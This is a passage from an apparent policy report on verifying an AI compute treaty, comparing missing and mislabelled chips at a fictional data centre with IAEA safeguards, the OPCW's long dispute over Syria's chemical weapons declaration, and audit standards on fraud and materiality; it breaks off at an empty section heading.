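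Vaddi and Acton propose a one-way rule for new types of bomber. A country could redesignate a non-nuclear bomber as nuclear, and the bomber would then count, but the country could never change it back. Such a rule would be difficult for data centre operators because they move chips between training and inference as demand changes, and every chip would soon be in the training category. A treaty could allow chips to move back if the operator used a conversion method that both sides had accepted beforehand and inspectors could see the result.

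### When nuclear material leaves the count

Nuclear safeguards are stricter, and a state cannot end them just by announcing that its nuclear material now has a peaceful purpose. Under the IAEA's model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, safeguards on material inside the country end only when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted too far for any relevant nuclear use, or has become practicably irrecoverable. A state that wants to use uranium for something non-nuclear, such as alloys or ceramics, must first agree with the IAEA on when safeguards may end.

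The IAEA also recognises an intermediate category, retained waste, for material that is currently unrecoverable but still in storage. The operator takes it off the active inventory and must report it again if it comes back into use.

By the IAEA's standard, monitoring would continue for a chip reassigned to inference, because it could still be used for training, and would end only if the chip were destroyed, for example by shredding. In practice, converted clusters could be handled like retained waste. The chips could stay in the register but move to a category with fewer inspections, with seals on the network equipment and a meter on the power supply. Inspectors would return if a seal broke or the pattern of power use changed.

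### Credit for early notice

A reclassification deserves more credit if the state announces it before anyone asks. A state can fit a later explanation to the question, but an early one has to survive checks that the state cannot foresee. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that among 1,000 quarterly declarations, 50 contain an honest mislabelling as large as the fictional site's and 10 use a false label to hide training. Operators correct half of the honest mistakes unprompted, cheats correct nothing until someone asks, and the verifier eventually asks about all the rest. All 25 early corrections are then honest, while 10 of the 35 late ones, or 29 per cent, hide training. A late correction is therefore a good reason to investigate, even though most late corrections in this example are honest.

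If early notice were trusted too much, cheats would start giving it. The notice therefore has to name the chips, dates and jobs specifically enough to be tested. Notice also does not prove that a conversion works, as the New START dispute showed.

Advance notice of every change would be impractical in a data centre that shifts chips between jobs many times a day. Fingerprints sent automatically as each job runs would serve much the same purpose, because they commit the operator to an account before the verifier asks anything. Operators could then give formal notice only of larger changes, such as converting a whole hall.

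Continued monitoring makes sense for a converted hall, because staff could return it to training. Monitoring cannot resolve the fictional state's 15 per cent, because the chips have already done that work. Suppose the January records and a sample of reruns support the new label for 12 of the 15 percentage points, and the records for the other 3 are missing. The verifier could accept the 12 and keep counting the other 3, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, as training, the more restricted category. Otherwise an operator could benefit from missing records. No approved run accounts for that training, so the discrepancy stays open. If the state then gave a different explanation for the missing records, its earlier answers would also lose some credibility, as happened when Syria kept revising its account of its chemical weapons.

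## Clarification requests and Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Syria gave its changing explanations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention, in force since 1997, each member must declare any chemical weapons it has and where it made and stored them, and then destroy the weapons. All members sit in the OPCW's Conference, and 41 of them sit in its Executive Council. A Director-General leads its Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors.

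Article IX of the Convention lets one member send another a clarification request, a formal question about a doubtful matter with a deadline for the answer.

### The steps of Article IX

A state with doubts should, whenever possible, first ask the other state directly. The other state must reply within ten days with enough information to settle the doubt and an explanation of how it does so. If a compute treaty copied this rule, a state that used repair tickets to explain 1,300 missing chips would have to show which ticket accounts for which serial number.

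A deadline does not guarantee a useful answer. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied in time, but those states complained that it had not answered their questions.

A state can also send its question through the Executive Council, which makes it harder to ignore. If the state that asked judges the answer inadequate, the Council asks again and may tell the Director-General to assemble a group of experts, normally from the Secretariat, to examine all the available information and write a factual report. If the state is still dissatisfied, it can call for a special session of the Council, and later of the whole Conference.

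| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| One state asks another directly | Answer within 10 days |
| A state asks through the Executive Council | Council forwards the question within 24 hours; answer within 10 days; Council passes the answer on within 24 hours |
| The state asks again, and experts may review the evidence | None |
| Special session of the Executive Council | None |
| Special session of the Conference | After 60 days without a solution, or earlier if the matter is urgent |
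| Challenge inspection | At any time; access to the site within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country |

The 60 days start when a state submits its request to the Council. A session of the Conference also needs the support of a third of the members, and it normally opens within 30 days of being requested. Both bodies can recommend measures to resolve the matter. The inspected state can also use Article IX to ask the Council to help clear up a doubt about its own compliance.

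This timetable could be too slow for compute. If the 1,300 chips missing from the fictional data centre were running somewhere at 30 per cent utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 30 days. That is half the time a state must normally wait before asking for a session of the Conference.

### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

A member can request a challenge inspection, which sends OPCW inspectors to any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention, so a suspected state cannot block an inspection with only a few allies on the Council.

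The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It may negotiate the site's boundary and what the inspectors see inside, to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. During these negotiations, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even when there seemed to be cause. The United States has publicly said for years that Russia and Iran are in breach of the Convention. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to confirm which poison was used, but it did not ask for inspectors to visit Russian laboratories.

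Governments rarely explain why they have not requested a challenge inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The accuser has to name a place and describe its concern, which may reveal an intelligence source. The inspectors might also find nothing. With 12 hours' notice and up to 108 hours of negotiation, five days can pass before they enter, and a state might use that time to clean up. An empty site would then look like proof of innocence. The accused state might retaliate by requesting an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's country, and if the Council thinks the accuser has abused its right, it can consider making the accuser pay. After almost three decades without a request, the first would itself be a major diplomatic event. The right to request an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

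A five-day wait for access would be a bigger problem at a data centre than at a chemical plant. Inspectors at the gate could stop a lorry full of chips, but staff inside could send a trained model abroad over the network and erase the logs in an afternoon. A compute treaty would need much faster access or records that the inspected state could not delete, such as the fingerprints that Cankaya proposes sending to the verifier as each job runs.

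### Informal questions

Most clarification happens without any state accusing another. Under Article VIII of the Convention, the Secretariat consults the state concerned about doubts that arise during routine verification, and informs the Council of those it cannot resolve. For example, if one country reports exporting more of a chemical than another reports importing, the Secretariat writes to both. The state that made a typing error can correct it without embarrassment, and no government has to use up political goodwill by asking.

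A state can leave informal questions unanswered for a long time. In late 2018, OPCW inspectors took a sample at Barzah, a Syrian research centre near Damascus. The sample contained a chemical that could have been a breakdown product of one of the substances the Convention restricts most tightly. The Syrian authorities promised to look into it. Two years later, the OPCW was still waiting for a sufficient explanation, according to *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons*, an article on al-bab, a website about the Arab world. A formal request under Article IX would have required an answer within ten days.

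### Syria's declaration and the team that checked it

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Many governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces, and the United States had threatened to bomb Syria. Syria's 2013 declaration listed 26 locations, which according to the OPCW (2025) contained 46 facilities connected with chemical weapons. Ships carried the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The Secretariat also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

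Disarmament worked well for the weapons Syria declared, even during a civil war, but it was much less certain that Syria had declared everything. In 2014 the Director-General set up a Declaration Assessment Team to find out. The team consulted Syrian officials rather than making formal requests under Article IX.

The team had stronger access rights than the Convention normally provides. In September 2013 the Executive Council had told the Secretariat to inspect any further site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought an inspection unwarranted or consultations had resolved the matter. In principle, this made a challenge inspection largely unnecessary, but a member state still had to know which site to identify.

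The team compared what officials and former weapons staff said with documents and with samples from equipment and soil. Former staff might be under pressure from the government, and Syria chose which documents to hand over. Samples were the hardest evidence to fake, but they were slow to collect and analyse. According to the research institute SIPRI, the team's 23rd round of consultations was due to begin in March 2020, but the pandemic delayed it until late September. The team then had to collect samples to replace some from an earlier visit. Results take time even when the government cooperates. In August 2025, inspectors took samples from corroded barrels buried in Syrian soil and gave the authorities a summary of the results the following January.

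Laboratory results nevertheless made many of Syria's statements hard to believe. Syria first declared four chemical warfare agents and added a fifth after consultations with the OPCW. Almost three years into the process, inspectors had detected four more whose presence Syria had not adequately explained. Syria amended its declaration many times, generally in response to what inspectors had found. These amendments made the declaration more accurate, but they were weak evidence of openness because they mostly confirmed what the inspectors already knew.

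The team kept a list of open questions, which it called outstanding issues. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report published in May, gives a total of 26 since 2014, 7 of them resolved. The seven closures show that the team did accept some answers. But 19 issues were open in both late 2020 and 2026, because new ones had appeared as old ones closed. The Secretariat said that the remaining issues involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

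For more than a decade the Secretariat repeated that the declaration could not be considered accurate and complete. In nuclear safeguards terms, this resembles an anomaly more than a finding of noncompliance. The Secretariat reported that it could not reach a conclusion and left the judgment to the member states.

### Explanations that did not hold up

#### An unfinished factory with traces of sarin

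Al-Sayed was an underground site about 40 kilometres west of the city of Homs. Syria told the OPCW that it had planned to mix sarin there and fill munitions with it, but never finished the project. Soil samples then showed traces of sarin's main ingredients. al-bab recounts what followed, drawing on a *Foreign Policy* report by Colum Lynch, who had seen a confidential OPCW document.

Syrian officials first suggested that the traces came from second-hand equipment. They said that international sanctions had forced them to take parts from other facilities, and that those parts must have been contaminated. They also suggested that the war had forced Syria to move equipment around the country, and that lorries had carried the chemicals in on their tyres. When the inspectors were not persuaded, officials said that scientists had carried out a top-secret experiment a decade earlier. The scientists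 had reportedly tried to combine sarin and another nerve agent, VX, in a single warhead, and a large amount had spilled. The officials could not produce any of the original documents.

The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible. Their order also hurt Syria's credibility, because Syria offered each new one after an earlier one had failed, when it already knew what the samples contained. The last explanation, if true, would mean that Syria's earlier description of al-Sayed was badly incomplete, since it had left out an accident with two nerve agents.

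An honest official may also guess wrongly before finding the right answer, especially about events ten years earlier in a country at war. Inspectors should therefore ask whether an explanation predicts something new that they can check. If lorry tyres had brought in the chemicals, for instance, traces should also turn up along the access road and where the lorries had come from. An explanation that relies on a secret experiment with no records or named witnesses gives inspectors very little to check.

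Another dispute concerned Hafir 1, an underground facility outside Damascus. Lynch reported that samples showed sarin in the equipment for mixing the agent and pouring it into missiles. They also showed ingredients of VX, which Syria had not at first admitted using there. Two mobile filling units above ground also had traces of sarin. Officials again gave explanations that changed and often contradicted one another.

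#### Eighty-five tonnes for research

Syria's own records showed that it had produced more of some chemicals than it had declared. At one point Syria said it had used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of sulfur mustard for research. The inspectors doubted this because research needs only tiny amounts. The Convention lets a member hold at most one tonne in total of the most restricted chemicals for research, medical and protective purposes.

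Research does consume chemicals, but the amount was far too large for research to explain. The same check on quantity would work for computing. An operator that attributes 10^22 FLOP to hardware tests may well be telling the truth, but if it attributes 10^25 FLOP to them, it should have reports of tests on that scale.

#### Converted shells and melted scrap

Syria also struggled to account for at least 2,000 chemical shells. It said it had adapted them for ordinary use and then fired or destroyed them. Inspectors doubted this too, because the conversion would hardly have been worth the effort and expense. This argument about motive is weaker evidence than a chemical sample, since armies sometimes do wasteful things. Syria could easily have rebutted it with work orders or a few surviving converted shells.

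In another case, Syria had agreed to keep the remains of some destroyed munitions and production equipment for further investigation, but inspectors found them gone on a later visit. A military official said he had sent them to a local smelting company, which had melted them down. An officer clearing out scrap might do that innocently, but the loss broke Syria's agreement and made some of the inspectors' questions impossible to answer. The fictional data centre created the same problem when it threw away 60 failed chips without keeping proof. The loss would look considerably worse if the data centre had agreed beforehand to keep them.

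### Ninety days, then a suspension

Questions about Syria's declaration stayed open for six years without the member states finding Syria in violation. They changed their position because of evidence that Syria had used chemical weapons. In April 2020 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which member states had created in 2018 to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks, reported on three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third.

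Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*, stresses that the later suspension of Syria's rights did not come from a technical dispute about incomplete paperwork. The attacks also settled part of that dispute. Syria had supposedly given up its whole arsenal by 2014, so if its air force was dropping sarin in 2017, either the declaration had left something out or Syria had made more since.

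On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to do the following:

- declare the facilities where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used in the three attacks;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and any related facilities;
- resolve all the outstanding issues in its original declaration.

When the 90 days ran out, Syria had done none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. The OPCW had never imposed such a penalty on a member before, according to Newsday (2026). Syria remained a member, still bound by all its obligations. The Conference acted under the Convention's own rules on members that fail to correct a violation, so it did not need to decide whether Syria had committed a material breach under general treaty law.

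None of these steps used Article IX. The demand relied on Article VIII, which lets the Council ask a state to correct its conduct by a set date, and the suspension on Article XII, which covers states that fail to do so. The process became formal only after the informal questions had produced a long record. Because of that record, the 90-day demand was quite specific, but Syria still did not comply. In June 2024, more than three years after the suspension, the Declaration Assessment Team was still trying to clarify Syria's declarations, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024).

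### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government accepted all of Syria's obligations under the Convention, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. On 1 June 2025 the Secretariat transferred the work of the Declaration Assessment Team to a new Office of Special Missions, which also took over the investigations of chemical attacks. Information from member states and other sources suggested that more than 100 locations, besides the 26 declared, might have been connected with chemical weapons.

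Syria's new authorities were cooperative, but OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025) records that they told the Secretariat they did not know which parts of the programme Assad's government had left out of its declaration. They could, however, give inspectors access to places, documents and people. Inspectors interviewed former weapons experts, collected samples and copied documents, including 34 sealed boxes that the authorities delivered in January 2026.

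Security threats forced OPCW staff to leave Syria in March 2026, after the war between Iran and the United States and Israel began. When inspectors returned, they visited several undeclared sites in the north of the coastal region and in central Syria. In May 2026, about twelve years after the Declaration Assessment Team started asking questions, the inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions at these sites, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the rockets included the type used at Ghouta in 2013.

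Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the amendment and a later inspection at a Security Council meeting that September, transcribed in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Syria had declared another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty chemical munitions and the two stores where it was keeping the new finds. In August, inspectors visited one of the stores for the first time, found that the inventories matched Syria's declarations and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. They had not verified the destruction of any Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

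#### Voting rights before a full answer

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing every measure the Council had demanded in 2020. The Director-General reported in May 2026 that Syria had still not completed any of them. But in November 2025 the Conference had already adopted the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights in view of any progress made. The Conference added that this decision set no precedent.

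The Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reported that the OPCW cited a change in circumstances. The decision was sensible, since a government that opens sites and reports what it finds is doing most of what the penalty was meant to achieve. But if members can replace a clear condition with a judgment about progress, the next suspended state may put its effort into seeming cooperative. Syria's declaration and the question of criminal responsibility for the attacks remained unresolved.

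#### The position at the end of 2026

*OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke of "important progress" at its annual conference in November 2026. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), from Syria's state news agency, reports that the country had also destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification. But several states told the Security Council in September that the 19 outstanding issues had not been resolved, and the OPCW has not accepted the declaration as complete.

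Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe a fully accurate declaration of Syria's chemical weapons would be possible. Israeli aircraft had bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, which may have eliminated some weapons but would also have destroyed evidence about them.

Russia, which had supported Assad, rejects much of this account. Its ambassador told the Security Council that the Secretariat had dragged the matter out for more than a decade to put pressure on Syria. He also said that armed groups had held much of the country and had used toxic chemicals themselves, and he wanted "clear, verifiable evidence" for anything attributed to the former government (The National, *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials*, 2026).

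The point about armed groups is partly plausible, because the Islamic State did use mustard agent, and years of fighting would explain many lost records. Syria's new rulers also have an interest in blaming the old ones. But a group without an air force would have little reason to build aerial bombs, and the OPCW's inspectors saw and counted the bombs themselves.

### How much one case can prove

The gaps in Syria's declaration did point to concealment. The sites that inspectors reached in 2026 contained chemical munitions and equipment that Assad's government should have declared in 2013, so the inspectors had been right to keep the file open despite lacking proof. The finds do not establish how much Syria hid. The munitions it declared in June were empty, nobody has publicly accounted for the missing tonnes of agent, and most of the questions about the declaration remain unanswered.

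Assad's government answered inspectors' questions for ten years without disclosing its hidden weapons, even though it lost its vote at the OPCW for more than three of those years. Inspectors gained access only after rebels overthrew the government. Libya likewise declared hidden chemical weapons only after its dictator had fallen. A compute treaty cannot rely on a change of government, because by the time one happens, any secretly trained model will have been in use for years.

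Compute discrepancies are also harder to resolve because training leaves little physical trace. Sarin leaves breakdown products in soil and steel, and samples from al-Sayed and Hafir 1 contradicted Syria's account long after work there had stopped. A chip that has finished a forbidden training run is physically much like one that has not. Inspectors who arrived twelve years later would have little to sample, so the evidence has to exist outside the state's control from the beginning.

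Missing evidence is also a poor guide to guilt by itself, as an incident under the new government shows. In January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW. The loss resembled that of the melted scrap under Assad, but this time the army opened an investigation, and Syria sent the OPCW its preliminary findings the following month. Inspectors can check those findings and compare any later account with them, although the findings don't prove the disappearance was innocent.

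The Syrian case doesn't show how often such gaps are innocent. It shows that a state with hidden weapons is likely to have gaps in its accounts, but a verifier needs to know how likely a state with gaps is to have hidden weapons. Estimating that would require knowing how many honest states also have gaps that stay open for years. Between 2025 and May 2026, the Secretariat visited more than 20 of the suspected locations, and at least four seemed to be places that Syria should have declared. That share, roughly a fifth, is only weak evidence because inspectors had not chosen the sites at random and had not finished analysing the results.

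Governments also don't always know what they own. In 2003 Albania declared about 16 tonnes of chemical agent that its former communist rulers had left in a mountain bunker. Nobody seriously suspected the new government of hiding it.

Iraq is the more troubling comparison. Before the 2003 war, UN inspectors could not reconcile Iraq's statements about its chemical and biological weapons with its records. Iraq had lied to them before and changed its story several times, and the American and British governments concluded that the unexplained quantities were hidden stocks. After the invasion, American search teams found only scattered old munitions. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not kept the records to prove it.

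Judged only by their accounts, Iraq in 2002 and Syria in 2016 would have been hard to tell apart. The 2017 sarin attacks in Syria provided evidence that did not depend on anyone's records. For compute, the equivalent might be supposedly scrapped chips found running at an undeclared site, or a model that the state could not have built with the training it declared.

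## Error, fraud and materiality in financial audits

Financial auditors also have to judge people partly by their records, and they do it often enough to have detailed rules. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor checks them for misstatements, which are differences between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. Inspectors at the fictional data centre are in a similar position. They have traced most of the 1,300 missing chips, but the operator cannot explain 70 of them.

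Fraud is intentional and error is not. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use, defines fraud in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. The revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of companies listed in the United States, makes the same distinction between fraud and error in *AS 2401*. Neither body asks auditors to decide whether fraud has occurred in the legal sense. Auditors act on a suspicion and leave that decision to others, much as nuclear inspectors report an anomaly and leave the finding of noncompliance to the IAEA's Board.

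Auditors look for theft as well as false accounts, and theft is a real possibility here. At 2025 prices, 70 H100s would be worth about $2.2 million. If an employee stole and sold them, the state would be a victim rather than a cheat, but its register would still be wrong and the chips unmonitored. An operator that had honestly lost such valuable equipment would normally want to know where it went, so a lack of interest would be a reason to investigate further.

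### Signs of intention

Auditors cannot observe intent, so they look for the conditions that usually accompany fraud: a motive, an opportunity and a way for those involved to justify it to themselves.

Motive is weak evidence of a violation when the parties are rival states, because almost any state under a compute treaty would have some reason to train a stronger model than it had declared. A specific motive is more informative. If the verifier refused to approve a laboratory's training run in January and chips disappeared in February, inspectors should ask about that laboratory.

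Auditors see an opportunity for fraud when the same person looks after an asset and records its movements, such as a storeroom manager who can hand out chips and edit the register. If two people split those jobs, they would have to cooperate to hide a theft, though either could still make a mistake.

Auditors can rarely see how someone justifies a fraud. The PCAOB notes that fraud need not begin as a grand plan. A manager may see a false figure as temporary and intend to correct it later. An engineer who lends 70 chips to a colleague's unapproved project "for a month" might think the same way.

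The standards also list warning signs in the records. Each of them could have an innocent cause.

| Warning sign | At the fictional data centre | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | No certificate for scrapped chips | Staff misfiled it or never asked for one |
| Altered document | A changed date in the gate log | A guard corrected a slip the same day |
| Last-minute adjustment | Seventy chips written off the night before the register is due | Staff leave all such work until the deadline |
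| Copy instead of an original | A photograph of a repairer's receipt | The repairer keeps the originals |
| Conflicting answers | Two managers name different warehouses | One of them is guessing |

Procedures that catch errors may miss fraud. Inspectors can find a number that a clerk mistyped in the register by comparing the register with the gate log, but this comparison won't reveal a theft if the thief has altered both records to agree. Auditors therefore vary their checks so that the company cannot predict them, and may arrive at a warehouse unannounced. The IAASB also suggests checking whether stacked goods form a hollow square, which would make the stock look larger than it is, much as dummy servers would in a storeroom.

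#### Orders from the top

Senior managers can tell staff to bypass a company's controls, which auditors call management override. The IAASB requires auditors to treat this as a fraud risk in every audit, however good the controls seem. Automatic records reduce accidental errors, but a manager with enough authority can have the records changed.

Under a treaty, the government takes the place of senior management, and it might give orders to the data centre, the customs service and the police. Good internal controls would make clerical errors and theft by staff less likely explanations for missing chips, but the verifier could learn little from them about a violation that the government itself had ordered.

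#### Errors that all favour one side

If a person's mistakes are honest, some of them should work against that person's interests. PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the American standard on evaluating audit results, therefore directs auditors to look at a company's estimates together. Each may be reasonable alone, but if they all raise profit or all lower it, the managers may be biased.

Suppose eight data centres each declare slightly fewer FLOP than the verifier estimates, and every gap is within the tolerance. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, all eight declarations would fall below the estimates only once in 256 times. But a bias in the verifier's method could cause the same pattern, just as a bias in American seismologists' methods led them to overestimate the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. Before it suspects the state, the verifier should test its method at a site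 where it already knows how much computing was done.

A company's response to its errors can also reveal bias. The PCAOB gives the example of managers who correct mistakes that understate profit but leave those that overstate it. A state might likewise hurry to correct inference work mislabelled as training but ignore training mislabelled as inference. Managers may also respond to a reported error by finding a new entry that cancels it. If an operator is told that 70 chips are missing and then finds an old delivery note showing that 70 never arrived, inspectors should ask why nobody noticed it earlier and ask the supplier for its copy.

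### When an error matters

An error is material if it would probably have changed the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. Auditors usually start with a percentage. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), the British edition of the international standard, gives as examples 5 per cent of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1 per cent of revenue or spending for a non-profit body. Auditors then work to a lower figure, because small errors can add up and some will go undetected. They also set separate, lower limits for items that readers especially care about, such as managers' pay.

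Those percentages would be far too high for chips under a strict treaty. Even 1 per cent of the fictional site's stock is 1,000 chips. In 39 days, those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Auditors may ignore an error only if it is "clearly trivial", a much lower threshold than materiality. The PCAOB requires them to set this threshold low enough that errors below it would not be material even in combination, allowing for errors they have not found. If there is any doubt, the error is not trivial. A mistyped serial number would probably be clearly trivial if the right chip is in the rack. A missing chip would not be, at least under a treaty that allows only 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, because 17 missing chips across a country could exceed that limit.

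#### Keeping a running list

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) requires auditors to list every misstatement that is not clearly trivial. They ask managers to correct each one and, if the managers refuse, find out why. They then judge whether the uncorrected misstatements are material, individually or together.

The list can include estimates of errors that nobody has found. Suppose inspectors check a random sample of 2,000 of the site's 100,000 serial numbers and cannot find two of the chips. The best estimate for the whole site is 100 missing chips, although with only two cases the true number could easily be from about 12 to 360. A wrong location or a missing signature has no quantity to add, but auditors still consider it alongside the rest.

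At the fictional site, the list would contain the 70 chips and the 60 scrapped without proof, for a total of 130 unresolved chips. Adding up missing chips matters even more across a country. If 20 data centres were each missing 15 chips, every site would be below the 16-chip limit, but the 300 chips together could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. It would also be odd for all 20 sites to be just below the limit.

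A surplus in one place does not automatically cancel a shortage in another. If a company overstates its revenue and its costs by the same amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading. Similarly, if seventy chips are missing from one data centre, seventy extra chips at another would explain the shortage only if the serial numbers matched. Auditors are especially careful about offsetting an exact figure with an estimate, so an operator that declared too many FLOP could not use the excess to excuse missing chips.

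#### Small errors that hide a breach

Companies sometimes assumed that errors below 5 per cent were immaterial. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejected this assumption, using the example of a company whose errors together overstated its profit by 4 per cent. The bulletin accepted a percentage as a first step in assessing materiality, but not as a substitute for considering the circumstances. A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, conceals an unlawful transaction or affects compliance with a regulation or a loan contract.

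Suppose a loan contract requires a company to hold at least $10 million in cash. The company has $9.99 million and reports $10.01 million. The error is only 0.2 per cent, but it hides a breach that would let the bank demand its money back.

SEC staff treat intent as evidence, but not proof, that a small misstatement is material, because managers are unlikely to falsify a figure they think nobody cares about. They also warn against deliberate misstatements that stay just below a percentage limit. In the United States, a deliberate misstatement can be unlawful even if it is immaterial, because a separate rule requires listed companies to keep reasonably accurate books. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a duty to keep an accurate chip register, which would have a similar effect.

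Experts quoted in Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) say the bulletin has held up well. But managers can also use judgment to excuse large errors. They often argue that an error above 5 per cent of profit is immaterial because profit was unusually low that year, and the SEC generally defers to them. An inspected state would also be tempted to excuse its errors, so a treaty should not let it decide which of them matter.

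### Are the 70 chips material?

The 70 missing chips are 0.07 per cent of the declared stock, far below any percentage that auditors normally use for materiality. They are also more than four times the 16-chip limit for an unmonitored facility in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At 30 per cent utilisation, they would take about 18 months to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but only five and a half days to reach 10^22, above which a training run requires approval.

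The limit is the better benchmark because it reflects what the treaty is meant to prevent, while the percentage depends mostly on the size of the site. At a site with a million chips, the same 70 would be 0.007 per cent of the stock but just as useful to someone violating the treaty. Under that draft, the 70 chips are material whether or not anyone took them deliberately.

With a looser ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the same chips would need about 1,500 years to complete a forbidden run, so the shortage would matter mainly as a sign of poor records or a larger diversion.

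Materiality only means that the inspectors should keep looking. Until someone finds the remains, 70 chips that a contractor crushed by mistake would be as material as 70 stolen ones. Treaty law has a separate test for whether a shortage is a material breach.

#### One rack or 500 records

Suppose the register has 500 records, each covering 200 chips. The 70 missing chips might all come from one rack, or 70 records might each be one chip short. The total is the same, but the two patterns require different investigations.

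A missing rack probably has a single cause. Staff may have moved it without updating the register, or registered it when it was ordered even though it never arrived. Power and network records should make both fairly easy to check, by showing whether the rack ever ran and when it stopped. A missing rack is also more dangerous than scattered chips, because it could contain everything needed to make the 70 chips work together. If it was running until the night before the inspection, the operator would need a very good explanation for its absence.

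Seventy scattered losses look more like ordinary carelessness, such as throwing out dead chips without recording it, but a thief who took one chip at a time would leave the same pattern. The losses also suggest that the site's controls have failed in many places. Auditors cannot assume that an error is isolated, and the IAASB warns that numerous misstatements at one location may indicate a risk of fraud even when their total is small.

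Inspectors could look for something the losses have in common. If one shift covers a quarter of the working hours, it should account for about 17 or 18 of the 70 missing chips. If it accounts for 50, they should interview the people on it. They could also check whether the missing chips had reported faults beforehand, since most chips that fail should do so. The missing rack is more urgent, but the scattered losses justify recounting more of the site and perhaps the operator's other sites.

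### Powers that a verifier may lack

Financial auditors work under domestic law. In the United States, an auditor who discovers an illegal act must tell the company's management and make sure its audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. Managers who commit fraud can go to prison. An official who signs a false compute declaration on a minister's orders would probably not risk prison in their own country.

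Financial auditors also have more leverage to get access than a verifier of AI compute would have over a state. The PCAOB treats a refusal to let auditors see records or speak to staff as a possible sign of fraud. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for a stated problem, or declines to give an opinion. Investors and lenders take this seriously, so companies have a strong reason to grant access. A verifier could also report that a register is accurate except for 70 chips, but a state does not need a clean opinion to keep its data centres running.

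When auditors suspect fraud, they normally question managers at least one level above the people who seem to be involved. If the suspect is the government, there is no higher level to question. Auditors also write directly to banks and customers, and the IAASB gives an example in which a bank replied that a company's account did not exist. A verifier could do the same with a chip manufacturer or repair firm that the inspected state does not control. Most auditors are not trained to recognise forged documents, and a state's intelligence service could produce better forgeries than most companies.

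A company usually pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be accommodating. A rival state verifying a treaty may instead have a reason to exaggerate discrepancies. Such a rival could call almost any error important, so a reasonable investor's judgment is a poor model for deciding what matters in a treaty. Negotiators would do better to define materiality in advance, based on the treaty's limits.

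Public-sector auditing is a closer comparison than corporate auditing because its main readers are often legislators and regulators rather than investors, and the auditor often cannot resign from a difficult case. The IAASB notes that officials may misreport spending to avoid breaching a legal limit. A state might misreport its chips for a similar reason. One difference is that public-sector auditors can rely on their own country's courts.

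### How often audits find fraud

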